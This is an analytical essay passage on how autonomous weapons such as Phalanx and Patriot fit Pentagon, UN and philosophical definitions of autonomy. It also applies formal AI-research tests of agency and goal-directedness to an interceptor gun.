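A weapon stays in the same category when its mode changes, because the definition covers any weapon that can select and engage targets unaided. The Pentagon therefore classes weapons with both kinds of mode as autonomous. A Patriot fire unit is still an autonomous weapon while its operators approve every shot, but under Wooldridge and Jennings's 1995 definition it would lose its autonomy whenever they did so.

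A missile can fall into a different category from the unit that launched it. A homing missile that locks on after launch counts as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures make it likely that the seeker will find only targets an operator selected. A PAC-3 fired on an operator's order fits that description. The Pentagon's directive does not cover unguided munitions such as Phalanx rounds.

In 2003 a PAC-3 missile hit an American F/A-18 that nobody had selected as a target. In the Pentagon's terms this was an "unintended engagement", the use of force against something that commanders or operators did not mean to attack. The Pentagon lists human error, software faults, decoys and surprises on the battlefield among the causes, and calls all of them failures. The classification is the same whether the machine or a person made the wrong choice, though investigators spend months trying to establish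 which it was.

### Lighter review for last-second defense

The Pentagon normally requires three senior officials, including the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development and again before it enters service. It exempts operator-supervised weapons from this review only if they target equipment rather than people and are used for local defense of an installation with personnel, or a vehicle or ship with people on board, against attacks that are time-critical or large enough to saturate the defenses.

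Phalanx on a destroyer meets every condition, and so does a Patriot battery that protects an air base from ballistic missiles, even if the battery stands some distance from the base. A Patriot that engages a lone bomber with three minutes to spare is a harder case, because such an attack is hardly time-critical. Hawley, the Army psychologist, made nearly the same distinction between ballistic missiles and aircraft.

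The philosophers Lundgren and Wood (2026) point out in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that an anti-materiel weapon may kill by design if its targets carry crews, as bombers do.

Phalanx gets one of the lightest reviews, even though few weapons do more by themselves, because the exemption depends on the speed of the attack, the kind of target and the presence of a supervisor, not on how autonomous the weapon is. An exempt weapon must still undergo testing, and officials must record why it qualifies. Its design must also let commanders and operators use "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

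Every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon must also break off an engagement or request further input if it cannot complete the engagement within limits that match its operators' intentions. The PAC-3 that hit the F/A-18 neither broke off nor requested input.

The Pentagon's Michael Horowitz called the 2023 revision "not a major policy change" and said it prohibited no particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense (2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that the changes were modest but considered the directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks.

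### The order for a new edition

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, by September 3, and a review every year after that. His order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), also calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of military AI. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. In November, Lundgren and Wood still took the American definition from the 2023 edition.

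The order reopened the argument over definitions. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favors updating the current terms rather than replacing them. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further and treats a whole "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to checking that it is destroyed, as a weapon system. That definition would fit the test in which THAAD tracked a ballistic missile and Patriot shot it down. It would also make it harder to say where the machine ends, since the chain may run through several units and their crews.

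Senator Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how the new edition would prevent friendly fire, including incidents involving semi-autonomous weapons and software that recommends targets. In 2003, Patriot operators acted on a computer error and killed the Tornado's crew in a friendly fire incident.

### The Red Cross and the critical functions

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, uses nearly the same definition as the Pentagon. As Lundgren and Wood summarize it, an autonomous weapon has autonomy in its "critical functions", those needed to select and engage targets. Autonomy in navigating or searching for targets would not be enough.

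Military planners often divide an engagement into six phases: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. "Fix" means to establish exactly where something is, and "target" means to choose what to attack. For the two interceptors, the division of labor looks like this:

| Phase | Automatic mode | Phalanx in manual mode, Patriot in semi-automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Machine | Machine |
| Fix | Machine | Machine |
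| Track | Machine | Machine |
| Target | Machine | Machine proposes, operator decides |
| Engage | Machine | Operator starts it, machine aims or guides |
| Assess | Machine | Machine |

In this scheme the modes differ only in whether the critical functions require an operator's consent. The Tornado's loss shows a weakness in focusing mainly on consent. The harmful error came earlier, when the computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, and the crew's consent did not correct it. Lundgren and Wood therefore want a definition to list every function in which a weapon is autonomous. They see much less danger in a machine tracking a target that a person has already identified than in a machine finding the target and handing it over.

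During a treaty conference in November 2026, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) urged states to preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Hepworth and colleagues note that the UN's expert group on such weapons has moved to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Both phrases describe what a person must be able to do, and a weapon's inner workings matter only so far as they help or prevent it.

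### Definitions that ask more of the machine

Some definitions do require the machine itself to have certain abilities. In 2017 Britain's Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Phalanx does not qualify, since it would fire on a friendly jet that met its targeting criteria. The ministry could therefore state that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons, although Royal Navy ships carried Phalanx. Lundgren and Wood suspect that the ministry chose the definition, which it has since softened, for this reason. A rule that covered only machines with humanlike understanding would exempt nearly every weapon now in service.

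In 2022, the philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard explicitly defined an autonomous weapon system as an artificial agent that meets several further conditions, which Lundgren and Wood quote in full. The definition refers to "internal states", which are roughly stored conditions that affect what the machine does next, and "transition rules", which determine how one state leads to another.

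| Taddeo and Blanchard's clause | Phalanx | Patriot |
|---|---|---|
| It is an artificial agent | Depends on the meaning of "agent" | Depends on the meaning of "agent" |
| It can change its own internal states to achieve a given goal | Yes: opens tracks, ranks them, corrects its aim | Yes: relabels tracks, re-sorts its queue |
| It does so in a dynamic environment without another agent's direct intervention | Yes | Yes |
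| It may also change its own transition rules (optional) | No | No: operators choose among fixed sets of weights |
| People deploy it to use kinetic force against a physical entity | Yes | Yes |
| It can identify, select or attack the target without another agent's intervention | Yes | Yes |

A skeptic could object that Phalanx fails the clause about internal states because the sky changes its states, much as cold air bends the metal strip in a thermostat. The objection is weaker against Patriot, whose computer records a miss if too much time passes without confirmation of a kill. The computer's own clock causes that change, which serves the goal of stopping the target. The drifting clock at Dhahran also changed an internal state, but that change served no goal, so it would not satisfy the clause.

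The goal only has to be "given", so a goal chosen by people counts. The last clause reads "identify, select *or* attack", so a weapon can meet it by identifying targets alone. Even a system that always needed an operator's order to fire could qualify, which makes this supposedly demanding definition wider than the Pentagon's on that point.

Whether Phalanx and Patriot meet the whole definition depends on what "artificial agent" means. If the clause about internal states gives the only requirement for being one, both weapons are agents in a minimal sense, close to the one used in AI textbooks. If "agent" adds a further condition, meeting the other clauses does not establish that they qualify.

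### Too broad and too narrow

Lundgren and Wood think that "artificial agent" is both too broad and too narrow. It could include a human clone, who would be an agent and, arguably, artificial. But they understand agency as the ability to make genuine choices and to answer for them, as a court expects of a sane adult. No present weapon has that ability, so on their reading the definition would apply only to weapons in science fiction.

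The example of the clone is far-fetched, and the charge of narrowness depends on a meaning of "agent" that Taddeo and Blanchard need not accept. Computer scientists often call programs agents without supposing that anyone could put them on trial, so much of this disagreement is about the word. The word still matters for a treaty, because lawyers from a hundred countries would read it in different ways, and a government could choose the reading that excluded its own weapons.

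Lundgren and Wood also argue, less convincingly, that a weapon able to change its internal states, and perhaps its programming, would be unlawful because nobody could test it properly beforehand or be sure of directing it at a military target. This is a serious worry for a weapon that rewrites its own rules in combat, but Taddeo and Blanchard make that ability optional. A change of internal state can be as ordinary as Patriot relabeling a track from unknown to hostile. If such changes made a weapon unlawful, Patriot would have been unlawful since the 1980s.

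The usual definition of autonomy in weapons, the ability to select and engage targets without further orders, covers interceptors whether or not they are agents. Lundgren and Wood note that it already includes missile interception systems, anti-radiation missiles and even landmines, many of which have been in service for decades. Read literally, it would also include military dogs and human soldiers. Since it fits both soldiers and landmines, it evidently does not measure agency.

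They offer a narrower base definition, which covers machine-based weapons that, "if properly functioning", can identify, select and engage targets without human input at the time. The condition matters for the Patriot battery at Dhahran, whose clock error left it unable to select a Scud. Read strictly, the Pentagon's "can select and engage" might exclude that battery until somebody restarted the computer. Under the new wording, the battery still counts as an autonomous weapon despite the fault.

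Lundgren and Wood then add terms to suit the purpose, such as the level of autonomy, the kind of target and whether the weapon learns. In their scheme Phalanx would be an anti-materiel gun, fixed to its ship, autonomous in all six phases and unable to learn. A regulator would learn more about Phalanx from that description than from the word "agent". Lundgren and Wood think regulation is less urgent for weapons that attack only objects, especially if nobody is on board the target.

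### The UN definition and the 2026 conference

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2026 their expert group agreed on a definition of *lethal* autonomous weapon systems. According to Lundgren and Wood, it largely follows the Pentagon's definition but adds that the weapon must be "capable of" causing deaths when it engages a target by itself.

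Lundgren and Wood argue that the definition includes interceptors, even though interceptors mostly strike objects, because debris from an intercepted missile can fall on a town and kill people. They consider the definition far too broad for this reason.

Phalanx and Patriot count as lethal even if debris is ignored, because both can engage crewed aircraft, as Patriot did with fatal results in 2003. The objection about debris matters more for an interceptor that fires only at unmanned targets, such as a land-based gun that stops mortar shells. Such a weapon would be lethal on a literal reading of "capable of", but perhaps not if states took the phrase to mean what the designers intended.

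States agreed on a definition but not on a treaty. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count of supporters halfway through the convention's review conference in November 2026. On November 20 the conference extended the expert group's work on a text until 2028, without agreeing to start negotiating a new protocol. It left the group to recommend whether the text should be binding, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The definition therefore imposes no new duty on the navies and armies that operate Phalanx and Patriot.

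### Responsibility without a responsible machine

Critics of autonomous weapons often warn of a responsibility gap, in which a machine kills unlawfully and nobody can fairly be blamed. The best-known version of the argument, in the philosopher Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007), does not require the machine to be a moral agent, although the warning can sound like a claim that the machine made the choice.

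Sparrow held that a war can be fought justly only if someone can answer for the deaths in it. An advanced weapon might choose to attack surrendering soldiers after its programmers had warned that it could act unpredictably, and when its commander neither ordered the attack nor could have foreseen it. Punishing the machine would be pointless, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such a weapon would be wrong, and compared it to sending child soldiers to fight, who act by themselves but are not fully responsible for what they do.

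The argument depends on the machine not being a moral agent. If it were one, it could take the blame itself and there would be no gap. The gap opens when people can no longer control or foresee what a device does, which can happen with one as simple as a sea mine.

Sparrow had in mind weapons far more sophisticated than Phalanx, and his critics doubt that the responsibility gap exists even for those. Marcus Schulzke (2013) argued that responsibility is shared along the chain of command, including by the people who decide how much freedom a weapon gets. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller (2016) compared weapons to bridges, which engineers build to an agreed tolerance for failure. They blamed whoever sets a reckless tolerance or fails to meet a reasonable one. Michael Robillard (2018) argued that a machine's apparent decisions carry out decisions its programmers have already made. None of these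 arguments requires the machine to be an agent either.

The record of the interceptors mostly supports the critics. Responsibility was thinly spread in both the Dhahran and Tornado cases, but it can be traced to people. At Dhahran, they were the officials who knew of the clock error and gave crews only a vague warning. In the Tornado case, they were the designers, the Army's trainers and whoever failed to load the identification codes.

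The Department of Defense directive assigns responsibility for these weapons in advance. The people who authorize, direct or operate them must use appropriate care and follow the law of war, and personnel remain responsible for the use of AI in them. The law similarly holds an owner liable when a guard dog bites a visitor, even though the dog pursued a goal and is an agent in the ordinary sense. An interceptor's inability to bear responsibility therefore does not make it a mere tool.

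The reprimand recommended for the tactical director in the F/A-18 case suggests that a person can be held responsible without having had control.

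## Formal tests of agency applied to an interceptor, 2018–2026

The weapons rules leave open whether an interceptor pursues a goal. Since 2018, several groups of AI researchers have tried to settle such questions by calculation and experiment, but none applied their methods to a weapon. The examples below apply them to a simplified Phalanx-like gun with invented numbers, and are original illustrations, not published results.

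### Agent or device?

Dennett held that we may credit a thing with goals if doing so helps us predict what it will do. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this idea into a calculation that compares two kinds of explanation for the same behavior. A "device" follows a rule that turns inputs into outputs, such as "if there is a wall ahead, turn". An "agent" has a goal and usually makes the best available move toward it. Each explanation gives some probability to the moves that the system actually made. If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

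P(agent, given the moves) = P(moves, if agent) ÷ [P(moves, if agent) + P(moves, if device)]

Orseau and colleagues tried this by steering an object around a simulated grid of squares with walls and four colored balloons. They calculated whether each path was better explained by an agent heading for one of the balloons or by a device reacting only to the square in front of it and to its own last move.

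The table shows the negative natural logarithm of the probability each explanation gave to the moves in each path. Lower values mean better predictions, and a gap of 1 means one explanation gave the moves about 2.7 times the probability the other did.

| Path | Error, device | Error, agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 steps in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
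| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turning at each wall it met | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Toward one balloon, then toward another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| 100 random steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, with 92% probability |

The clumsy path to the blue balloon still counts as pursuing a goal, because the balloon is hard to reach by accident. The path that changed balloons counts only because Orseau and colleagues let the agent switch goals midway. Without that allowance, the agent explanation had an error of 92.1 and would have fit worse than the non-agent explanation.

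The path along the walls is the relevant example for an interceptor. A single reaction predicts that path so well that the goal an observer might attribute to the object, avoiding walls, adds nothing to the prediction.

### Twenty moves of a gun

Suppose a gun can shift its aim one step up, down, left or right at a time, and its radar shows four objects in different directions. The gun makes 20 moves, all to the left, and each is the single best move toward one of the objects.

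Under the agent explanation, any of the four objects could be the goal, so each gets a weight of 1/4. The observer does not know how often the gun errs, so the formula averages over every possible error rate, which gives 20 best moves out of 20 a probability of 1/21. The other three objects add almost nothing, so

P(moves, if agent) = 1/4 × 1/21 ≈ 0.012

The simplest device explanation ignores everything the gun senses and only learns which move it favors. This model gives the first move left a probability of 1/4, the second 2/5, the third 3/6, and so on up to 20/23 for the last. Multiplied together, these come to

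P(moves, if device) = 6/10,626 ≈ 0.0006

An observer who considers only these two explanations should assign a probability of 0.012 ÷ (0.012 + 0.0006), or about 95 percent, to the gun being an agent.

If the missile swerves, the evidence for agency looks overwhelming. Suppose the gun moves left ten times and then, as the missile climbs, up ten times. The agent explanation still gives these moves a probability of 0.012, since each was the best one available. The device explanation now gives them a probability of about 0.000000003, so the odds in favor of an agent are nearly four million to one. The gun is correcting course after a disturbance, which Ernest Nagel took as the sign of goal-directedness.

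An engineer would instead explain the gun as a device that follows the rule "turn toward the tracked object". If this rule has a weight of 1/4 among the device models, with the same allowance for errors as before, and the other device models are dropped, the rule gives the 20 moves a probability of 1/4 × 1/21. The agent explanation gives the same probability, so the probability that the gun is an agent falls to 50 percent. Watching for longer does not change this, because the rule and the goal always predict the same moves, whether or not the missile swerves.

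An engineer who knew from the software which object the gun would rank first could raise the rule's weight to 1, which would lower the agent reading to 20 percent. If the engineer also used that knowledge to pick out the goal, the agent reading would go back up to 50 percent.

So the result depends heavily on which rules the observer thought of. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call the probability subjective. They also describe a more general version that depends less on the observer's choice of rules. It includes every rule that a computer could follow and halves a rule's starting weight for each extra bit needed to write it down, so a rule ten bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight.

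This version has trouble separating agents from devices, because adding a program that works out the best move from the goal turns any agent description into a device description. That program has a fixed length, so the device explanation is at most a fixed amount longer than the agent explanation. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalizing rules that take a long time to compute, since working out the best move is often slow.

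That remedy does little to separate the two readings of an interceptor, because the interceptor's best move is quick to compute. Proportional navigation, the usual steering rule for homing missiles, is one line of arithmetic whether engineers write it as a reaction to a turning line of sight or as a forecast of a miss. Orseau and colleagues describe a thermostat as on a "knife edge" for the same reason, since "heat if it is too cold" and "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple.

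A purely reactive system can count as an agent if describing its goal is much simpler than describing its mechanism. One example is the policy network of AlphaGo, the program that beat top human players at the board game go. The network can play well without looking ahead, but a mechanical description of it would be a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at go" takes a few words. By this standard, Phalanx falls short of being a clear agent because its rule is so easy to state, and its lack of foresight is irrelevant.

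### What if the gun's actions had different effects?

Kenton and colleagues raise two objections to this method. First, it considers only what a system actually does, so it could mistake an inanimate object for an agent. For example, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe behaves exactly as if it were trying to stop the water. Second, the method struggles when a system has very few possible behaviors. If a gun's only choice is whether to fire, no description in terms of goals can be much shorter than "fire".

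Their own definition asks whether a system would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. They illustrate it with a mouse that stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go only 75 percent of the time. The cheese is on the right 90 percent of the time. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability

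0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

Suppose the ice gets worse and the mouse slips the wrong way 75 percent of the time. If it goes right, it now succeeds only 30 percent of the time, so a mouse that has learned this will go left to slip right. The rock in the pipe would do nothing if someone widened the pipe.

Kenton and colleagues turn this into a procedure using a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Its ordinary variables are the mouse's move, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a "mechanism", a second variable that sets how the first depends on its causes. The mechanism of the position is how slippery the ice is, and the mechanism of the move is the mouse's decision rule. An experimenter changes only one mechanism at a time and draws an arrow from it to any other mechanism that responds.

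A further experiment distinguishes goals from means. If the mouse's position stopped affecting whether it got the cheese, the mouse would no longer respond to changes in the ice, so its position was only a means. The mouse responds to the cheese's location for the sake of the cheese, so the cheese is its goal. Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure finds exactly the right decisions and goals under five assumptions, including that agents always respond in the best way to a change.

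For the gun, the variables are the command to the mount, the path of the rounds, and whether they hit. An experimenter could make three changes.

Suppose a bent barrel sends the rounds 3 meters to the left of the missile. If closed-loop spotting halves the miss with each correction, the rounds pass within 10 centimeters of the missile after five corrections.

**Reversed controls.** If someone crosses the wires, swapping left and right, the same software increases the miss by half at each step instead of halving it. The miss grows from 3 meters to 4.5, 6.75 and 10.1, and reaches about 23 meters after five corrections.

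If a drone approaches the ship more slowly than the minimum speed set in the software, the computer rules it out as a target. It would do the same however many such drones came.

| Change | The gun | The crew | The designers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds drift to one side | Corrects within the burst | Need do nothing | Need do nothing |
| Controls reversed | Aims worse and worse | Stop the gun and find the fault | Could add a self-check |
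| Slow drone | Ignores it | Can lower the minimum speed | Can add sensors and software |

The drifting rounds are the hardest to classify. The gun's commands changed, but its rule, "turn by half the measured miss", stayed the same. Kenton and colleagues count adopting a new rule as adaptation, but not acting differently on new information. On that reading, the gun adapts to none of the three changes.

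A modeler could also leave the measurement out of the graph and record only the aim the gun settles on in each burst. That aim changes when the drift changes, so the same gun would look adaptive. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, make a similar complaint about the mouse example. If someone draws the mouse's graph without labeling any variable as a mechanism, the procedure finds no agent, although the causes and effects are the same.

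The gun could also easily be made to pass the test with reversed controls. A few lines of software could switch the direction of the correction whenever two corrections in a row had made the miss bigger. The misses would then be 3, 4.5, 6.75, 3.4 and 1.7 meters. The gun would have changed its rule because its actions affected the world differently, as the definition requires. It would be odd if that small addition turned the gun into an agent. However, Kenton and colleagues intend a low bar, and say that the six traits on Richard Ngo's list, including self-awareness and planning, describe a much stronger sense of agency.

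### The gun and its makers

Phalanx could not fire on slow drones until its makers built the Block 1B version, a change the gun could not make itself. Similarly, the Patriot battery at Dhahran could not correct its drifting clock, but the Army's Patriot office could.

Because of this kind of adaptation, Kenton and colleagues count a thermostat as an agent only together with the process that created it. They extend the point to AI programs trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and training strengthens the ones that earn reward. The finished program is generally not an agent by their definition, because it would keep using the same policy in a changed world. The training process is an agent, because it would have produced a different policy in a different world. They think simple agents often owe much of their goal-directedness to the process that made them.

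By Kenton and colleagues' standard, which depends on whether a system can still change, a Phalanx with a trained neural network for recognizing targets would be no more an agent than the present one if the Navy froze the network before installing it. Dretske located agency in what a creature has learned from its own past, so he could reach a different conclusion about a gun that had learned from its own engagements and then stopped learning.

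If the makers are included, almost any product can be counted as part of an agent. The builders of a bridge would have made it stronger if they had expected heavier trucks, so the bridge and its builders would together be an agent too. The makers of Phalanx are engineers and naval officers, who are agents with or without the gun, so we learn little about the gun by calling the combination an agent. This approach is more informative when no person chooses each adjustment, as in the training of a neural network or the evolution of a reflex.

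It does help with prediction over longer periods. The gun corrects its aim within a second, its crew can change its settings in minutes, and its designers may take years to change what it can detect. An attacker who discovers that slow drones get through can rely on that the same night, but probably not for the life of the ship.

### The same gun in different frames

Abel and colleagues argue that no one can say whether a system is an agent except relative to a frame, meaning a set of choices that the observer makes beforehand. They work with four conditions adapted from Barandiaran and colleagues: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to reach it. Each condition needs a choice:

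- *Boundary.* The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which we may count as part of the person or as part of the world.
- *Source of action.* The answer depends on which causes the observer puts in the model, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge.
- *Goal.* Even a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees. The observer needs some principle for telling meaningful goals from empty ones.
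- *Adaptation.* A fixed rule gives different outputs for different inputs. Whether that counts as adapting depends on what sort of change the observer has in mind.

The table applies the four conditions to the three things one might count as the interceptor: the missile in flight, the fire unit, and the fire unit with its crew.

| Condition | PAC-3 missile near its target | Phalanx mount in automatic mode | Patriot fire unit with its crew |
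|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | The missile's body | The mount, unless the ship's command system is controlling it | Unclear, since headquarters and other radars may take part |
| Source of its actions | Yes, if the account begins after launch; no, if it includes the launch | Yes, if the account begins after the crew sets the mode; no, if it includes the crew's settings | Yes, except where headquarters gives the order |
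| Meaningful goal | Yes for a pilot trying to escape; doubtful for an engineer with the code | Yes for an attacker; doubtful for an engineer | Yes on almost any principle |
| Adaptation | Yes, if a change of course counts; no, if only a change of rule counts | Yes, if a change of aim counts; no, if only a change of rule counts | Yes, since the crew can change the settings |

The choice of frame matters most for the missile and the mount. Abel and colleagues require all four conditions, so a strict choice on one of them is enough to deny that either machine is an agent. The fire unit with its crew counts as an agent in nearly every frame, while a single Phalanx round counts as one in almost none. The round gets its energy from the gun, so even a generous observer would have trouble calling it the source of its own movement.

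Leaving a variable out of the model can also change what the goal seems to be. Kenton and colleagues note that if a model omits what an agent cares about, the procedure will mark the nearest variable before it as the goal. In a model of Phalanx and its makers that leaves out whether the ship survives, the goal would be the destruction of the missile. If the model also leaves out the missile, the goal becomes the disappearance of a radar echo. Israel Scheffler wrote about a similar difficulty in 1959, concerning goals that are always reached together.

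Within the widest boundary, the parts may or may not act together as one agent. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, treat a group as a single agent when doing so correctly predicts how the whole group responds to changes. They tested the idea on five simulated countries whose citizens, 1,000 in all, voted on how much to pollute. When countries took the median vote, a model that treated each country as one agent cut the prediction error by 89 percent compared with assuming no change. When each country let a randomly chosen citizen decide, the model did 9 percent worse than assuming no change.

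Anything counts as an agent if its goal can be one that every outcome satisfies equally, so they reserve the term "non-trivial agent" for one whose behavior changes when the mechanisms around it change. They also prove that, under certain technical conditions, a whole cannot be a non-trivial agent if none of its parts changes its rule. The Phalanx radars, computer and mount all follow fixed rules, so under those conditions grouping them as a fire unit would not create a non-trivial agent.

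The same result applies to an operator who approves whatever the computer proposes, since that is also a fixed rule. Adding such an operator to a fire unit therefore does not make the whole an agent. An operator who sometimes refuses because the situation has changed removes this obstacle, but that alone does not show that the crew and the machine act as a single agent.

Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument and leave a formal definition of a frame to later work. They do not know which principles for choosing a frame are defensible, though they suggest Dennett's, which is to choose the frame that predicts or explains best. *A Matter of Time* (2026), which seeks a general theory of agency, warns against leaving too much to the observer. A flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell all keep themselves in some recurring state. If something counted as an agent whenever an observer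 could identify a preferred state for it, the word "agent" would no longer distinguish them.

This worry is serious if people choose frames at will, but much less so if their purpose fixes the frame. A pilot trying to get past a Patriot battery needs to predict the fire unit and can treat it as an agent. An investigator who wants to know who could have stopped a launch has to include the crew and the people who wrote the software. The pilot and the investigator give different answers about the same battery, and neither is wrong.

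### Can anyone measure a goal?

MacDermott and colleagues think goal-directedness comes in degrees and propose a measure of it called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). They start with a candidate goal and imagine a range of systems that pursue it, from one with no skill to one with perfect skill, each behaving as randomly as its level of skill allows. They then pick the system that best predicts the real one, and the score is how much better its predictions are than random guesses.

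In the paper's example, a mouse goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time. The best model assigns an average log-probability of −0.50 to its moves, and random guessing assigns −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

A gun that makes 20 separate left-or-right corrections, all toward the target, scores 20 × 0.69, or about 13.9. If only 80 percent are toward the target, it scores about 4. The gun with the crossed wires, which always turns away from the target, also scores about 13.9. This is because MEG measures how unlikely it is that a system's record came about by accident, and turning away every time is as unlikely as turning toward the target every time. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such a system a negative score instead.

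"Measuring Goal-Directedness" tested MEG on a simulated walk along a cliff, where wind sometimes blew the walker upward. The walker's score fell toward zero as its moves became more random. The score also fell when the goal was enlarged from one square to four, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence that the walker was trying to reach it. By the same logic, a Patriot that hits a slow airliner gives less evidence of goal-directedness than one that hits a warhead, even though hitting the airliner is a worse outcome.

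MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score depends heavily on the choice of variables. A perfect gun scores 0.69 per correction if the observer describes each correction as "left or right", but can score up to 4.6 if the observer describes it as a choice among 100 bearings. If the observer may pick any goal, including the gun's own movements, every fully predictable system gets the maximum score.

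The score also covers only the tested conditions. If a Phalanx were tested only against enemy missiles, the goals "stop enemy missiles" and "stop anything that comes at the ship fast enough" would score equally well, although only the second fits how it would treat a friendly jet.

Another formal test, from Biehl and Virgo's *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), checks whether a system's inner workings are consistent with those of a rational agent, rather than comparing predictions. The system's internal states must behave like beliefs about things it cannot observe directly, and its actions must be the best ones given those beliefs and a goal. A gun's stored track of a missile looks like a belief about where the missile is. But many guns with good aim would fail a strict version of the test for the goal of saving the ship, because their software takes shortcuts that a perfectly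 rational agent would not.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They point out that goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse in a maze may be after a particular piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and its behavior fits all three. Similarly, a Patriot missile's goal could be to hit a particular bomber, any hostile aircraft, or the strongest radar reflection nearby.

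Another objection to maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is that its models assume a world that does not react to the system. If two mice are after the same cheese, each has to guess what the other will do, including what the other expects it to do, and the calculation soon becomes unmanageable. Such reactions are common in air defense. Bomber pilots, for example, learned to vary their altitude to defeat the M-9 predictor.

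Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside a system does not solve the problem of identifying its goals, because many different mechanisms can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's internal numbers which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance, though Rajcic and Søgaard allow that they may have used the wrong kind of classifier, which weakens this evidence. They also argue that a goal need not be wholly inside the system. For example, a mouse that has learned to look for something yellow may still have cheese as its goal.

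*The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override of AI systems, briefly replies to this kind of skepticism. It argues that a measure such as MEG makes the observer's interpretation explicit, because it reports goal-directedness relative to named candidate goals. This seems right within limits. Another researcher can check a score of 13.9 for "turn toward the target", even though someone had to choose the goal and the variables. Rajcic and Søgaard concede something similar, that the measures can be useful if researchers are open about the assumptions.

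*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* adds a different reason to distrust behavior alone: outside constraints can hide what a system can do. In manual mode, for example, Phalanx never fires by itself, and an observer who saw only that mode would miss an ability that the crew can turn on with a switch.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined both the behavior and the internal representations of OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B as it navigated text mazes. The model did worse in larger and more cluttered mazes, but rotating or mirroring a maze made no significant difference, which suggests that it was responding to the task rather than to how a particular maze looked.

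Some mazes contained a key that opened nothing. The model picked it up in 17 percent of its attempts, and 75 percent of its wrong moves were toward the key. Its behavior does not show whether it wanted the key or was only distracted by it. The researchers decoded a rough map from the model's internal activity. The map included the model's position and the goal, and the model's moves mostly matched it.

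Phalanx is much easier to inspect than a language model because its engineers wrote the software and can list what it stores. The list includes tracks, priorities and speed limits, but nothing that stands for "enemy". This answers the question about the friendly jet without a test, but it leaves open what the gun's goal is. Someone could still say that the goal is to protect the ship and that the speed limits play the same role as the color yellow.

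In *Math for AI safety*, a survey for mathematicians, Levine (2026) thinks that agency comes in degrees, from a thermostat through a chess engine to a person, and that mathematicians could help define goals and beliefs precisely enough to measure them. Levine accepts that a calculator's goal belongs solely to its user, but thinks this no longer describes AI agents that carry out long projects well. An interceptor fits neither case neatly, because its user supplies the purpose, as with a calculator, but may not know which object it will shoot at.

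Rajcic and Søgaard prefer to test a system in a realistic simulation with other agents and observe its behavior under different conditions. This is practical for an interceptor because a simulation that included friendly aircraft with broken transponders could have revealed the danger to the Tornado before the war, whatever anyone thought about Patriot's goals.

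## Bounded AI services and the idea of a bounded agent, 2019–2026

Researchers who worry about advanced AI often care less about whether a system has a goal than about what it could do to achieve that goal. A Phalanx mount can only point and fire one gun. Since 2012, writers on AI have debated whether engineers could keep far more capable machines within equally firm limits.

### Tools and agents

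The argument began with a proposal for AI that gives advice and never acts on it. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky argued that a research group studying the dangers of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, had neglected the difference between an agent and a tool.

Karnofsky described a tool and an agent as programs that both begin by calculating which action would most increase some quantity. A tool then shows a person the result, along with its likely consequences and some alternatives, while an agent carries out the action. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but leaves the driver free to take another. He expected general-purpose AI to work as a tool by default and thought this would be much safer.

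In Karnofsky's terms, Patriot is a tool in semi-automatic mode and an agent in automatic mode. Karnofsky noticed that many programs can run either way. IBM's Watson answered questions by itself on the quiz show *Jeopardy*, but it could instead have shown someone its top answers with their scores.

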